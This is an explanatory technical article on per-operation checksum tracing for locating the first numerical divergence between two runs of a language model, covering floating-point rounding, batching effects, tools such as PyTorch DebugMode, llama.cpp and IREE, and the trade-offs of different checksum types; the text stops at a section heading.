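# Per-operation checksum tracing: finding where two runs of a model first diverge

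## What is a per-operation checksum trace, and why do two runs of one model differ?

Per-operation checksum tracing is a method for debugging neural networks. As a model runs, a recorder computes a checksum, or short fingerprint, of the numbers each operation produces and writes it to a log. An engineer can then compare the logs of two runs that should agree and find the first operation where the numbers differ. This is useful for language models because two runs of the same model on the same input often produce different text.

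Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded a small case of two runs diverging. They gave the same questions to the same models and changed only the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of questions in a batch. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token (a word or a piece of one). Two answers to one question matched word for word until one run continued with "know" and the other with "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the second, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. Greedy decoding isn't random and the weights (the model's learned numbers) were the same, so the difference must have come from the arithmetic. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the four models, ran in a common 16-bit number format, its answers to over 90 percent of the problems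 in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, diverged somewhere across 12 setups.

### A run as a list of operations

A language model produces a token by running a forward pass, an ordered series of operations that each take in and output tensors (arrays of numbers). *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduced a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, bit for bit in software. This model has a typical layout. An embedding step turns each token of the prompt into a row of numbers, and the rows then pass through 36 transformer blocks in series. Each block has an attention part, which mixes information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. After the last block, a normalization rescales the result, and a matrix multiplication turns it into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The blocks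 contain many smaller operations, mostly matrix multiplications, normalizations and additions, and nearly every one uses the output of an earlier one.

A model generates an answer by repeating the forward pass. The first pass processes the whole prompt and produces the first new token, and each later pass produces one more. The software stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that later passes don't have to recompute them. A numerical difference in the twentieth pass can therefore affect the fiftieth through the text, if it changed a token, or through the cached keys and values, even if every token stayed the same.

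On a GPU, a compiled routine called a kernel carries out one operation or several at once. Libraries hold many kernels for the same operation and pick one at run time. These kernels implement the same formula but may add the numbers in different orders.

### Why the order of a sum matters

A computer keeps only so many binary digits of a number and rounds away the rest. The 16-bit format in the "know" and "have" case, bfloat16, keeps 8 significant bits. That is enough for every whole number up to 256, but between 256 and 512 it reaches only the even ones. The sum 256 + 1 therefore has no exact result. It falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties picks the neighbor whose last bit is zero, which is 256. Hence:

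```
(256 + 1) + 1  →  256 + 1  →  256
256 + (1 + 1)  →  256 + 2  →  258
```

Both answers are correct bfloat16 arithmetic. They differ because of the reduction order, which is the order in which the additions happen. Formats with more digits have the same problem, but at larger numbers. FP32, the 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant bits and goes wrong in the same way at 16,777,216. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders and get identical bits in FP32, but a different last bit in bfloat16.

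The 256 example exaggerates what happens inside a matrix multiplication, where, as Cankaya describes, the GPU keeps the running sum in FP32 and rounds to bfloat16 only when it stores the result. Adding the numbers in a different order changes the last digits of the running sum, and the final rounding often removes the difference. But when the sum is near the midpoint between two neighboring bfloat16 values, the stored results can differ by the full gap between those values.

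Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They ran each text alone twice and then in a batch of 32, and compared the gap between the two highest logits. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing in bfloat16, FP16 or FP32. Batching left the gap exactly the same about half the time in both 16-bit formats. The smallest nonzero change was 8 times larger in bfloat16 than in FP16, which is consistent with FP16 having three more significant bits (2³ = 8). Batching changed the top token at 320 of 32,640 positions in bfloat16, at 45 in FP16 and at none in FP32.

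The opening case is consistent with this. Probabilities of 49.75 and 43.91 percent correspond to logits about 0.125 apart, which is one bfloat16 step if the logits lay between 16 and 32. In the other run, the two logits were nearly equal.

### What changes the order or the arithmetic

Each number that a matrix multiplication gives out is a sum of many products, often thousands. Part of the order is in the chip itself: on an NVIDIA A100, the matrix units add bfloat16 products in groups of eight. Software decides everything above that level. Two runs of one model can differ because of:

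- kernel choice, which depends on tensor shapes, number formats and the library version;
- batch size, since a server that groups more requests together changes the tensor shapes, and with them the kernel or the way it splits its sums;
- hardware, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, report for one model, prompt and software stack on different GPUs;
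- precision: Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different greedy outputs from bfloat16 and FP16 on identical hardware;
- parallel layout, because splitting a matrix multiplication over several GPUs turns one sum into partial sums that the GPUs must then combine;
- plain bugs, such as a wrong formula or two threads that write to the same memory without waiting for each other;
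- faulty chips that return a wrong number and raise no error.

GPUs mostly do not behave randomly, although people often call differences between runs "nondeterminism". Cankaya repeated runs with the same GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and split across GPUs, and the results were identical in every bit, even on different physical cards of the same model. The exception was a kernel for certain compressed weights. It used atomic additions, which add partial results to the sum in whatever order the threads finish. Repeated runs of Qwen 3 8B diverged with that kernel but agreed with another kernel for the same weights.

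A public chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero (the setting for greedy decoding). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarizes an argument by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that batching causes most of this variation. The server groups each prompt with whatever other users have just sent, so the same prompt lands in batches of different sizes. Batch-invariant kernels remove this cause by keeping the order of arithmetic the same regardless of the batch, but they run somewhat slower.

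The effect of batching also varies with text length. Using bfloat16 and a batch of 8, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the gap changed at about 54 percent of positions in 384-token texts and at none in 512-token texts. A test that used only 512-token texts would therefore miss the problem.

Tracing works because rounding depends on the setup and is repeatable. Two runs can in principle agree to the last bit over a long stretch, so the place where they stop agreeing is informative. If rounding differed at random on every run, exact comparison would fail almost at once and an engineer would learn nothing from it.

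### A pair of traces

A checksum is a short value computed from a tensor, so that a program can compare two tensors without storing them. Equal tensors always have the same checksum, but unequal tensors sometimes do too, and how often depends on the formula. A trace is the ordered record of a run's operations with their checksums, shapes, data types and positions in the model. This report uses two terms from *TTrace* (2025), a system for checking distributed training: the reference run is the standard, and the candidate run is the one being checked against it. The first divergence, or onset, is the earliest matched operation at which the two runs' tensors differ.

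We can build a toy pair of runs from the sum in the bfloat16 example. The input is the vector (128, 1, −1). The checksum is the sum of absolute values, which the recorder computes with more precision than it needs. The reference run adds the numbers from left to right, and the candidate run adds 1 and −1 first.

| Step | Operation | Output | Reference checksum | Candidate checksum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
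| 1 | look up the vector | 3 numbers, bfloat16 | 130 | 130 | match |
| 2 | multiply by the weights 2, 1, −1 | 3 numbers, bfloat16 | 258 | 258 | match |
| 3 | add up | 1 number, bfloat16 | 256 | 258 | **first divergence** |
| 4 | halve | 1 number, bfloat16 | 128 | 129 | mismatch |

Step 4 worked correctly, but its results differ because it halved a number that already differed. In a real model, most mismatches after the first are inherited in the same way, so the first is the one to investigate.

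*DebugMode*, a prototype feature of the widely used neural-network library PyTorch, prints logs very similar to this one. Its tutorial runs a three-step function twice, once directly and once through a compiler deliberately altered to replace cosine with sine. The first step has the checksum 2.823 in both logs. At the second step, the checksum is 6.760 in the direct run and 4.617 in the compiled run. The checksums then also differ at the third step, an ordinary addition.

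### Why outputs are too little and whole tensors too much

Comparing final answers takes less work than any trace, but the text usually changes late, if at all. *How Floating-Point Determinism Affects LLM Reproducibility* recounts a Thinking Machines test in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

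The tensors may already have differed during those 102 shared tokens. Yuan and colleagues found that, before outputs diverged in this way, the setups chose the same tokens with slightly different probabilities. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) traces this delay in a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Changing the order in which the model adds up those sub-networks' outputs alters internal tensors first, then later layers and routing choices, and only then the visible text.

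Comparing outputs also doesn't show why two runs differ. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and in several batches, and the answer from the batch of eight first differed from the solo answer at token 58. Verma offers a changed reduction order as a plausible explanation but could not confirm it, because the experiment recorded nothing from inside the model. When Verma later repeated the sweep, the divergence did not recur.

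A similar problem arises in training, where engineers mostly watch the loss, a single number for how badly the model predicts its data. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty kernel that corrupted a few rows of one table on one GPU out of more than a thousand. The loss differed from that of a correct run by about 0.00001 at the first step where the two curves diverged.

At the other extreme, an engineer could save every tensor to find where two runs first diverge. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of AI accelerators, goes through full outputs layer by layer until it reaches the first operator that diverges. But for a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a model with 4,096 numbers per token, one tensor in bfloat16 fills about 82 megabytes. With 36 blocks and, say, ten such tensors in each, a single forward pass produces nearly 30 gigabytes to write, move and compare. The checksums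 of the same tensors, at 8 bytes each, fit in 3 kilobytes. Zhou and colleagues rule out full dumps for large training runs as too resource-intensive.

### Where, why, and whether it matters

The toy traces and the PyTorch logs show the same pattern of agreement, then a mismatch, then more mismatches below it, even though a legitimate change in the order of a sum produced one pair and a wrong function produced the other. Recording and matching checksums in a good trace can locate where two runs diverge, but explaining why requires knowing what else differed between the runs, and sometimes judging how large a rounding difference should be. *TTrace* has a separate checker for deciding whether a difference comes from rounding or a bug.

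Whether the difference matters depends on what the output is for. Verma distinguishes changed text from a changed task result, since two differently worded answers can reach the same number. Yuan and colleagues report that, across the 12 setups in bfloat16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of competition problems, and 1.04 points on MATH500. Some of that gap is due to test size, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems and one changed answer moves the score by 3.33 points.

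## How is a trace recorded while a model runs?

To record a trace, an engineer needs extra code that runs around every operation. That code can sit in the framework that calls the operations, in the compiler that turns them into kernels, or in the program that launches the kernels. The steps for one operation are much the same in each case:

```
record(operation, inputs):
    input_checksums  = checksum of every input tensor
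    outputs          = run the operation on the inputs
    output_checksums = checksum of every output tensor
    append to the trace:
        operation name, module path, token position,
        shape and data type of every tensor,
        input_checksums, output_checksums
    return outputs
```

The recorder computes input checksums before each operation runs because some operations work in place, writing their result over one of their inputs. Software often adds a block's output to the running activations this way to save memory. If the recorder computed the input checksum afterwards for such an operation, it would use the result instead of the original input. The source code of DebugMode, the PyTorch tool that produced the cosine and sine logs, gives this reason.

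Input checksums add work, but with them an engineer can separate an operation that caused a difference from one that only received it. A small example in the PyTorch tutorial draws two random 8 × 8 matrices, sets the negative numbers in the first to zero (an operation called ReLU) and multiplies the result by the second. The log contains these checksums:

| Operation | Input checksums | Output checksum |
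|---|---|---|
| draw first matrix | none | 50.117 |
| draw second matrix | none | 71.434 |
| ReLU | 50.117 | 26.509 |
| matrix multiplication | 26.509 and 71.434 | 136.201 |

The value 26.509 appears twice, once as the output of ReLU and once as an input of the multiplication. If the two values differed, something else must have written to that memory in between, such as a thread that wrote too early. A trace with only output checksums would put the first divergence at the multiplication, even though the multiplication was computed correctly.

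The other fields identify the operation. A model with 36 identical blocks runs the same matrix multiplication at the same shapes 36 times in each forward pass, so the operation's name and tensor shapes don't identify it uniquely. The module path, which is the operation's place in the model, shows which block ran it, and the token position shows which forward pass it belongs to. DebugMode has no field for token position, so an engineer who traces a long answer could start a new log for each pass. DebugMode can also record the file and line of model code that called each operation, and a number for each tensor that shows which operation produced it.

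### DebugMode in eager and compiled code

In eager mode, the default, Python starts each operation when it reaches it in the model's code. Each call goes through a dispatcher, which picks the right routine for the device and number format. DebugMode is a dispatch mode, which is a hook in the dispatcher. It intercepts each call, logs it, runs the operation and returns the result. The engineer wraps the model call in a DebugMode block without changing the model's code. A separate setting, `log_tensor_hashes`, adds a checksum of every output, and an option adds checksums of the inputs.

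The log lists PyTorch's basic operations, which are smaller than the layers in a model's code. In the PyTorch tutorial, each linear layer appears as two operations, a transposition and a combined step that multiplies two matrices and adds a bias. Optional markers such as `Bar.abc.l1` show which layer each pair belongs to. When a model runs on several devices, the log also records the communication between them. In an example in PyTorch's source code, one matrix multiplication is split over eight devices. Under that multiplication, the log lists the step that gathers the pieces of one matrix, then the smaller multiplication that each device performs.

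Compiled code is harder to trace. `torch.compile` captures a model's operations as a graph, then generates code for the graph as a whole. DebugMode turns itself off during compilation and back on when the compiled code runs. According to a comment in PyTorch's source code, `torch.compile` would otherwise always fall back to eager execution under DebugMode. An engineer would then mistake a trace of the eager program for a trace of the compiled one.

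The log's contents then depend on the compiler's backend, the part that produces the code. One backend, `aot_eager`, captures the graph but still runs it with the ordinary operations. The tutorial runs a small model in eager mode and through this backend, and the two logs list the same operations with identical checksums. The default backend, TorchInductor, writes new GPU kernels in a language called Triton. Triton kernels do not pass through the dispatcher, so a dispatch mode would normally miss them. DebugMode uses separate code to compute checksums of each Triton kernel's memory buffers before and after the launch.

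The tutorial's example is a ReLU followed by a matrix multiplication, on 3 × 3 matrices:

| Buffer of the ReLU kernel | Checksum before | Checksum after |
|---|---|---|
| input | 7.583 | 7.583 |
| output | 5.458 | 4.271 |

The multiplication that follows has 4.271 among its input checksums, as it should. The 5.458 comes from whatever the output buffer's memory held before the kernel wrote to it, so it has no meaning for the model and could differ between two correct runs. PyTorch's function for comparing two logs leaves out input checksums by default, and DebugMode computes none for operations that only reserve memory.

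DebugMode's checksum calculations also add twelve lines to this log. For each of the four checksums in the table, DebugMode converts the buffer to 64-bit numbers, adds up their absolute values and copies the total to the CPU. The copy makes the CPU wait for the GPU, so tracing changes the timing of a run even when it changes none of the numbers. TorchInductor may time several candidate kernels before choosing one, but DebugMode doesn't log these trial launches.

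As of version 2.10, PyTorch supports source lines and layer markers only in eager mode, so traces of compiled code lack these labels. An option in the source code restores them for `aot_eager` by stepping through the captured graph one node at a time instead of running the compiled code.

The comparison function, `check_hash_mismatches`, takes two logs and stops with an error unless they have the same number of entries and the entries at each position have the same kind of call, operation name and depth of nesting. If the logs match in these ways, it returns every pair of checksums that differ, with the operation's name and the relative difference. The cosine and sine example would trigger the error because the second entry has a different name in each log; the tutorial compares the printed logs instead. Comparing an eager run with a TorchInductor run would usually fail in the same way, so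 the function is best suited to comparing two runs of one program.

### Other places to record

Engineers used the same idea before DebugMode existed. Riach (2019), in *Determinism in Deep Learning*, presented a tool that NVIDIA had developed for TensorFlow, Google's neural-network library. An engineer inserted probe operations at named places in the model and trained it twice, and the tool identified the place and the training step where the runs first differed. According to a post in the forum thread *Determinism in pytorch?*, the tool compared hashes of different operations and showed differences in red. The causes of divergence in Riach's talk included atomic additions in the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. Another problem appeared only every few thousand steps, at random places. Riach added a way to save and compare whole tensors to investigate it, and the problem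 disappeared after a driver update. NVIDIA planned to release the tool in a public package, *TensorFlow Determinism*.

Inference programs that do not use Python offer other places to attach a recorder. For example, llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, represents a forward pass as a graph with one node per operation. Its example *eval-callback.cpp* shows how to attach a function to this graph. The scheduler calls the function twice for each node, first to check whether it needs the data and then to pass it the finished tensor. The function copies the tensor out of GPU memory if necessary, then prints its name, data type, operation and shape, the names and shapes of its inputs, a few of its values and the sum of all of them. For a tensor in a compressed (quantized) format, it omits the values and the sum. This example copies the whole tensor, whereas DebugMode computes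 its checksum on the GPU and copies back a single number.

The graph for the model Phi-2 and the one-word prompt "hello" has 1,225 nodes in llama.cpp. Some of these nodes only reinterpret a tensor's shape and do no arithmetic. Tensor names aren't always unique. In the sample output from llama.cpp, two different operations in the first block both produce a tensor called `Qcur-0`, so a program that matched entries between two traces by tensor name alone could match the wrong ones.

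The second of these operations rotates pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position. In the sample, every printed value is the same before and after the rotation, because the prompt's only token is at position zero, where the angle is zero. Two programs with different rotation formulas could therefore have matching traces for this prompt, so an engineer needs a longer prompt to test position handling.

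IREE is a compiler that divides a model into dispatches, pieces of work that it launches separately. IREE's *Model development debugging* describes a compiler flag that adds trace points for every dispatch's input and output tensors, and another that ends the program after a chosen dispatch to keep the log short. The trace points print whole tensors by default. IREE's *samples/sink_callback/README.md* calls this infeasible for large models and instead uses a callback that logs only each tensor's mean. Its second example runs two versions of a model in parallel to find the one dispatch that differs. This is most useful when the versions diverge early, since the program can stop without running the rest. IREE's *Integration test debugging* warns that such comparisons work only if the compiler used the same logic to divide the model into dispatches in both runs.

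*KernelTrace* is a much smaller record, from the Rust software package aprender-cbtop. It has eight fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `kernel_name` | the routine, for example `rope_neox_indirect_12_128` |
| `layer_idx` | number of the transformer layer |
| `position` | position in the token sequence |
| `input_checksum` | checksum of the first 64 input numbers |
| `output_checksum` | checksum of the first 64 output numbers |
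| `params` | the kernel's settings, as text |
| `time_us` | running time in microseconds |
| `backend` | CPU, CUDA (NVIDIA GPUs) or Vulkan (a general GPU interface) |

The layer and position fields distinguish repeated operations, and the backend field makes it possible to compare a CPU run with a GPU run. But shape and data type have no fields of their own and would have to go into the settings. There is only one input checksum, although a matrix multiplication has two inputs. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, 64 numbers cover less than 2 percent of the first token's row and nothing of any later token in the same tensor. A similar record in the library trueno keeps only the name, layer, position and output checksum.

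TorchTitan is a PyTorch library for training large models. Its guide *Numerics Debugging* builds on DebugMode and contains instructions for an AI coding agent, which adds a recorder to the library's code, makes two short runs and later removes it. In the guide's example, the first training step is a warm-up and the recorder logs only the second. The recorder computes statistics of each tensor in 64-bit precision during the run, without keeping the tensor, so the recorded step needs about 10 to 40 percent more memory and the other steps need no extra memory. Each GPU gets its own log. A separate program pairs the operations of the two runs on a web page and marks the differences in red.

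### Layer, operation or kernel

These recorders differ mainly in granularity, meaning how much computation one record covers. A finer trace narrows down the cause, but it is larger and harder to match with another trace.

| Level | One record covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| layer | a named part of the model, such as an attention part or a whole block | which operation inside it differed first |
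| operation | one call, such as a matrix multiplication | the kernel that the library picked, and any steps inside a combined operation |
| kernel | one launch on the GPU, which may carry out several operations | values that exist only while the kernel runs, and sometimes the place in the model |

Layers are the easiest to match when two programs implement the same model differently. Modular, a company with its own inference engine, suggests attaching hooks to the named modules of a PyTorch reference model and comparing each saved tensor with its counterpart in the engine. The operations inside a layer can differ between the two programs, as long as both have a tensor at the end of the layer that should hold the same numbers.

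A layer trace can also put the first divergence too late. Rounding may remove a small difference before the layer ends, and ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero. The layer's output can then match across the two runs even though a tensor inside the layer differed. If the same operation also produces a difference in a later layer, and that difference reaches the layer's output, the trace will point to the later layer.

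An operation-level trace avoids much of this, but it records little about the kernels underneath. DebugMode logs a matrix multiplication as one operation whichever kernel the library uses. If two runs first diverge there because the library picked different kernels, the engineer sees equal inputs and unequal outputs but not the cause. A profiler could show which kernels ran. The trace can also omit intermediate results inside a combined operation. In the tutorial's linear layer, for example, the matrix product before the bias is added has no record of its own. A single record can also cover much more of the model. ExecuTorch, software for running models on phones and other small devices, can hand part of a model to a separate library, and its debugger treats each such call as one operator, according to PyTorch.

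An engineer can start with a broad search and then narrow it. vLLM's *MSProbe Debugging Guide* recommends this for a version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. The engineer first finds the token where the problem appears, then records the computation around it. The tool, msprobe, can record layers, operations or both, and can limit the trace to certain passes, devices or named operations. In the guide's examples, it saves statistics such as the minimum, maximum and mean by default, with a bit-level checksum as an option. Once these have narrowed the search, the engineer can save the full tensors for a few operations. DebugMode has a similar option that keeps a copy of every output.

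### Fused kernels and the switch to eager mode

A fused kernel carries out several operations in a single launch. Without fusion, each operation writes its result to GPU memory and the next one reads it back. A fused kernel keeps intermediate results in registers, which is faster, and writes only the final result to memory, so a recorder outside the kernel has no intermediate tensor to compute a checksum from. Common attention kernels are fused. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the full table of attention scores would have 100 million entries per attention head, and these kernels work through it in small tiles without storing the whole table.

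The obvious solution is to turn fusion off, but that can change the numbers. Take the bfloat16 sum from the toy example and suppose that a model adds 1 to 256 in one operation and 1 again in the next:

```
two kernels:   256 + 1 → stored as 256,    256 + 1 → stored as 256
fused kernel:  256 + 1 → 257 in FP32,      257 + 1 → stored as 258
```

The separate kernels round to bfloat16 after each addition, while the fused kernel keeps the intermediate sum in FP32 and rounds once. An engineer who switches to eager mode to inspect the fused kernel's computation will find an intermediate value of 256, which never occurred in the fused run. The final result also differs between the two runs.

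Many recorders nevertheless need eager mode. According to vllm-metax's *msprobe Precision Debugging Guide*, msprobe needs it because it relies on hooks in the model's Python code. A serving engine can save time by recording a sequence of kernel launches once, as a graph, and replaying it for later tokens. The replay does not run that Python code, so the hooks do not fire. An earlier version of vLLM's Ascend guide listed support only for eager mode. The newer version also describes recording in graph mode, with a component that the user has to build from source. For standard vLLM, MindStudio's *Precision Data Collection in the vLLM Scenario* still requires eager mode.

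NVIDIA's inference compiler, TensorRT, has a similar problem. To inspect an intermediate tensor, an engineer marks it as a network output, which forces TensorRT to write it to memory. NVIDIA warns that this can inhibit optimizations and so change the results. In a 2022 support thread, a user named Slyne reported that a model ran without errors until the debugging tool marked its tensors as outputs. A TensorRT collaborator replied that marking every tensor breaks layer fusion, and advised marking a few at a time and halving the search range until the faulty layer is found. NVIDIA also notes that TensorRT may choose different layer implementations each time it builds a network, so rebuilding alone may change the results.

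Printing from compiled PyTorch code used to cause a similar disturbance, because a `print` or logging call made the compiler split the graph at that point. PyTorch's *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile* presents functions that can log norms or hashes without such a split, so many checks no longer need eager mode. But the compiled code still has to produce the logged tensor in memory for the function to read, which may affect which operations the compiler fuses.

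Recording only the inputs and outputs of the existing kernels, as DebugMode does for Triton, is less intrusive. The trace is coarser, but it is still a trace of the program the engineer set out to study. If it isn't detailed enough and the engineer has to break up a kernel, they can compare the final logits with those of an untraced run on the same input. If any bit differs, the recorder has changed the computation, and the first divergence in the new trace may not be the one in the original run.

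## Which checksum should be used, and what does each one miss?

No short checksum is good at both detecting a one-bit change in a tensor and showing roughly how far apart two tensors are. A checksum that changes completely at the slightest difference doesn't show how large the difference is, while one that changes only a little for a small difference sometimes doesn't change at all.

*TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a storage system for model weights that keeps two fingerprints of every tensor for this reason. A 16-byte hash of the raw bytes, xxHash128, finds exact duplicates. An 8-kilobyte sketch estimates the fraction of bits that differ between two non-identical tensors.

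Two numbers can be close in value but far apart in bits, or the reverse. In bfloat16, 1 and −1 differ only in the sign bit, while 1 and the number just below it, 0.99609375, differ in eight bits. The sketch measures distance in bits, which matters for compression. An engineer comparing two runs usually cares about distance in value, which norms and random-projection fingerprints reflect better.

### Sums and norms

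The simplest checksum adds up all the numbers in a tensor. The llama.cpp example prints this sum, and IREE's callback logs the mean. Both miss positive and negative changes that cancel out. For example, [1, −2, 3] and [2, −3, 3] both sum to 2.

The L1 norm, DebugMode's default, adds up the absolute values:

```
‖x‖₁ = |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|
```

The L1 norm separates the two vectors above, which have norms of 6 and 8, but it ignores signs. For example, [1, −2, 3] and [1, 2, 3] both have a norm of 6, so the norm misses a kernel that drops a minus sign.

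Sums and norms also ignore the order of elements. In one of the tutorial's logs, a 4 × 4 matrix correctly has the checksum 12.583 both before and after a transposition, but a compiler that left out the transposition would produce the same checksum and shape.

PyTorch describes the norm as easy to interpret because close tensors have close norms. The gap between two tensors' norms is at most the sum of the absolute differences between their elements, so a large gap proves a large difference. The cosine and sine checksums from the tutorial, for example, are 32 percent apart, far too much for rounding to explain. But tensors with close or equal norms can still differ substantially. The norms of [1, −2, 3] and [1, 2, 3] are equal although the second elements differ by 4.

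The norm is also a long sum, so computing it introduces rounding error. DebugMode computes it in 64-bit precision, which is enough for most purposes but can still miss very small changes. For example, if the tensor of 10,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each is in FP32 and its numbers average 1 in absolute value, the norm is about 41 million. Neighboring 64-bit numbers of that size are about 0.0000000075 apart. A last-bit change to an element near 0.01 is about an eighth of that gap, so it usually disappears in rounding. Two devices that add in different orders can also get slightly different norms for identical tensors.

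### XOR

XOR compares two binary numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. For example, 0110 ⊕ 0011 = 0101. An XOR checksum combines all the words of a tensor in this way:

```
X = w₁ ⊕ w₂ ⊕ … ⊕ wₘ
```

Each bit of an XOR checksum records whether an odd or even number of the tensor's words have a 1 in that position, so flipping any single bit in the tensor changes the checksum. XOR involves no rounding and gives the same result in any order, so thousands of GPU threads can each process a piece of the tensor.

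An XOR checksum also misses changes in the order of the data. If a tensor has the rows 0110 and 0011, its checksum is 0101, and swapping the rows doesn't change it. Identical corruptions cancel in pairs, so the checksum misses those too. Flipping the last bit of both rows gives 0111 and 0010, and the checksum is still 0101.

OpGuard, the system Zhou and colleagues built for debugging training runs, computes a 32-bit checksum from a tensor's 4-byte words. If the tensor's size in bytes is not a multiple of four, OpGuard pads the last word with zeros. Each word holds one FP32 number or two 16-bit numbers. In a 16-bit format, swapping two neighboring numbers therefore usually changes the checksum, but swapping numbers two places apart never does.

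DebugMode offers XOR as an alternative to the norm, but its XOR function works differently from OpGuard's. According to PyTorch's *torch.hash_tensor*, the function converts each element to its 64-bit equivalent and then combines the 64-bit words. Each element has its own word, so reordering the elements doesn't change the result. The tutorial warns that the hash is 0 for a tensor whose elements are all equal. By the formula, this holds only when the number of elements is even, as it is for most tensors in a language model. With an even number of elements, a tensor of all ones would have the same checksum as a tensor of all zeros.

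### Hashes that depend on order

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using XOR in place of subtraction, and keeps the remainder. For example, with the divisor 1011 and three zeros appended to the data, 1101 leaves the remainder 001, while 1011, which has the same bits in a different order, leaves 000. A 32-bit CRC detects any corruption confined to 32 consecutive bits, which is why network and storage software often uses it.

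FNV-1a processes one byte at a time. The pseudocode in IETF's *FNV* (2024) amounts to:

```
hash = starting value
for each byte:
    hash = (hash XOR byte) × fixed prime
```

A toy version that starts at 5, XORs in each byte and then multiplies by 3 shows how byte order changes the checksum. The bytes 1, 2 give (5 ⊕ 1) × 3 = 12 and then (12 ⊕ 2) × 3 = 42, while the bytes 2, 1 give 21 and then 60. But each step needs the previous result, so a GPU cannot easily split the work among threads.

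*KernelTrace* uses a 64-bit FNV-1a hash but applies it only to the first 64 numbers of a tensor. In a vector of 2,560 numbers, that is 2.5 percent, so the hash misses a single changed number at a random position 97.5 percent of the time, and ten changed numbers about 78 percent of the time. When a tensor holds a whole prompt, the hash covers only part of the first token's row. In a model that generates text, each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so these checksums could match throughout the pass even if every later token were wrong.

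Cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256 also depend on order, and they are designed so that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, even on purpose. However, they are slow. Yang, in *Add torch.utils._content_store (#99809)*, needed to hash up to 80 gigabytes of tensors at a time and estimated that a conventional cryptographic hash would take minutes. The 30 gigabytes from one long prompt's forward pass would take over a third as long.

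Yang instead wrote a hash that runs on the GPU. It multiplies each element by one random number and adds another, both specific to the element's position, then combines the results with XOR. This lets it detect swapped rows. It does this five times and joins the 32-bit results into a 160-bit hash. Both runs must use the same random numbers, but the generator produces different ones on different devices, according to a comment in PyTorch's *_content_store.py*. The hash is therefore unsuitable for comparing a CPU run with a GPU run. It also assumes tensors of equal length.

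Some fast hashes, such as xxHash128, also work without random numbers. TensorDex took in models at 22.9 gigabytes per second on 192 processor threads, including hashing with xxHash128 and compression. At that speed, 30 gigabytes would take 1.3 seconds, although a recorder for a GPU run would first have to copy the tensors to the CPU.

This table applies the checksums to small FP32 tensors. "Hash" stands for CRC-32, FNV-1a or SHA-256 over all the bytes in order.

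| Change | Sum | L1 norm | XOR | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, −2, 3] to [1, 2, 3] | detects | **misses** | detects | detects |
| [1, −2, 3] to [2, −3, 3] | **misses** | detects | detects | detects |
| [1, −2, 3] to [3, −2, 1] | **misses** | **misses** | **misses** | detects |
| [5, 5, 1] to [7, 7, 1] | detects | detects | **misses** | detects |
| [0, 1] to [−0, 1] | **misses** | **misses** | detects | detects |

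### When bits and meaning differ

It is usually better to miss the change in the last row of the table. Floating-point formats have two zeros, 0 and −0, which differ in the sign bit but compare as equal. If one program computes ReLU as the larger of x and 0, and another multiplies negative numbers by 0, then −3 can become 0 in the first and −0 in the second. Hashes of the bytes will then differ, although the difference will almost never affect the answer.

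NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0 divided by 0) causes problems for both kinds of checksum. One NaN turns a sum or norm into NaN regardless of the other elements. Because NaN is defined as unequal to itself, an ordinary comparison of two NaN checksums reports a mismatch even if the tensors are identical. A byte hash matches for identical tensors, but bfloat16 has 254 bit patterns that all mean NaN, so two tensors that differ only in which patterns they use can have different hashes.

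Padding is a more common problem. Kernels often allocate a tensor larger than they need and leave the extra elements unwritten, so a checksum of the full tensor includes meaningless leftover values, as with the unwritten output buffer in the Triton log. In one large training framework, engineers using OpGuard found five kinds of harmless mismatch. Three were padded outputs with extra elements that no later operation read, and the other two were records of the random-number generator's state. If the recorder has the tensor's real length, it can leave the padding out of the checksum.

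If the recorder hashes raw memory, the memory layout can cause two errors. PyTorch can transpose a matrix without moving any data, by changing only the rule that maps rows and columns to memory addresses. The matrix and its transpose then have the same hash, although they are different tensors. The same matrix also has different hashes if one program stores it by rows and the other by columns. Reading the elements in logical order avoids both errors.

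Data type can also change the checksum. In hexadecimal, the number 1 is 3F80 in bfloat16 and 3F800000 in FP32, so hashes of the raw bytes differ. `torch.hash_tensor` and DebugMode's norm convert to 64 bits first, so equal values give equal checksums. That helps when the two runs are supposed to use different formats, but it also means the checksum can miss an unintended change of format, which then appears only in the trace's data-type field.

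### OpGuard's sensitivity test

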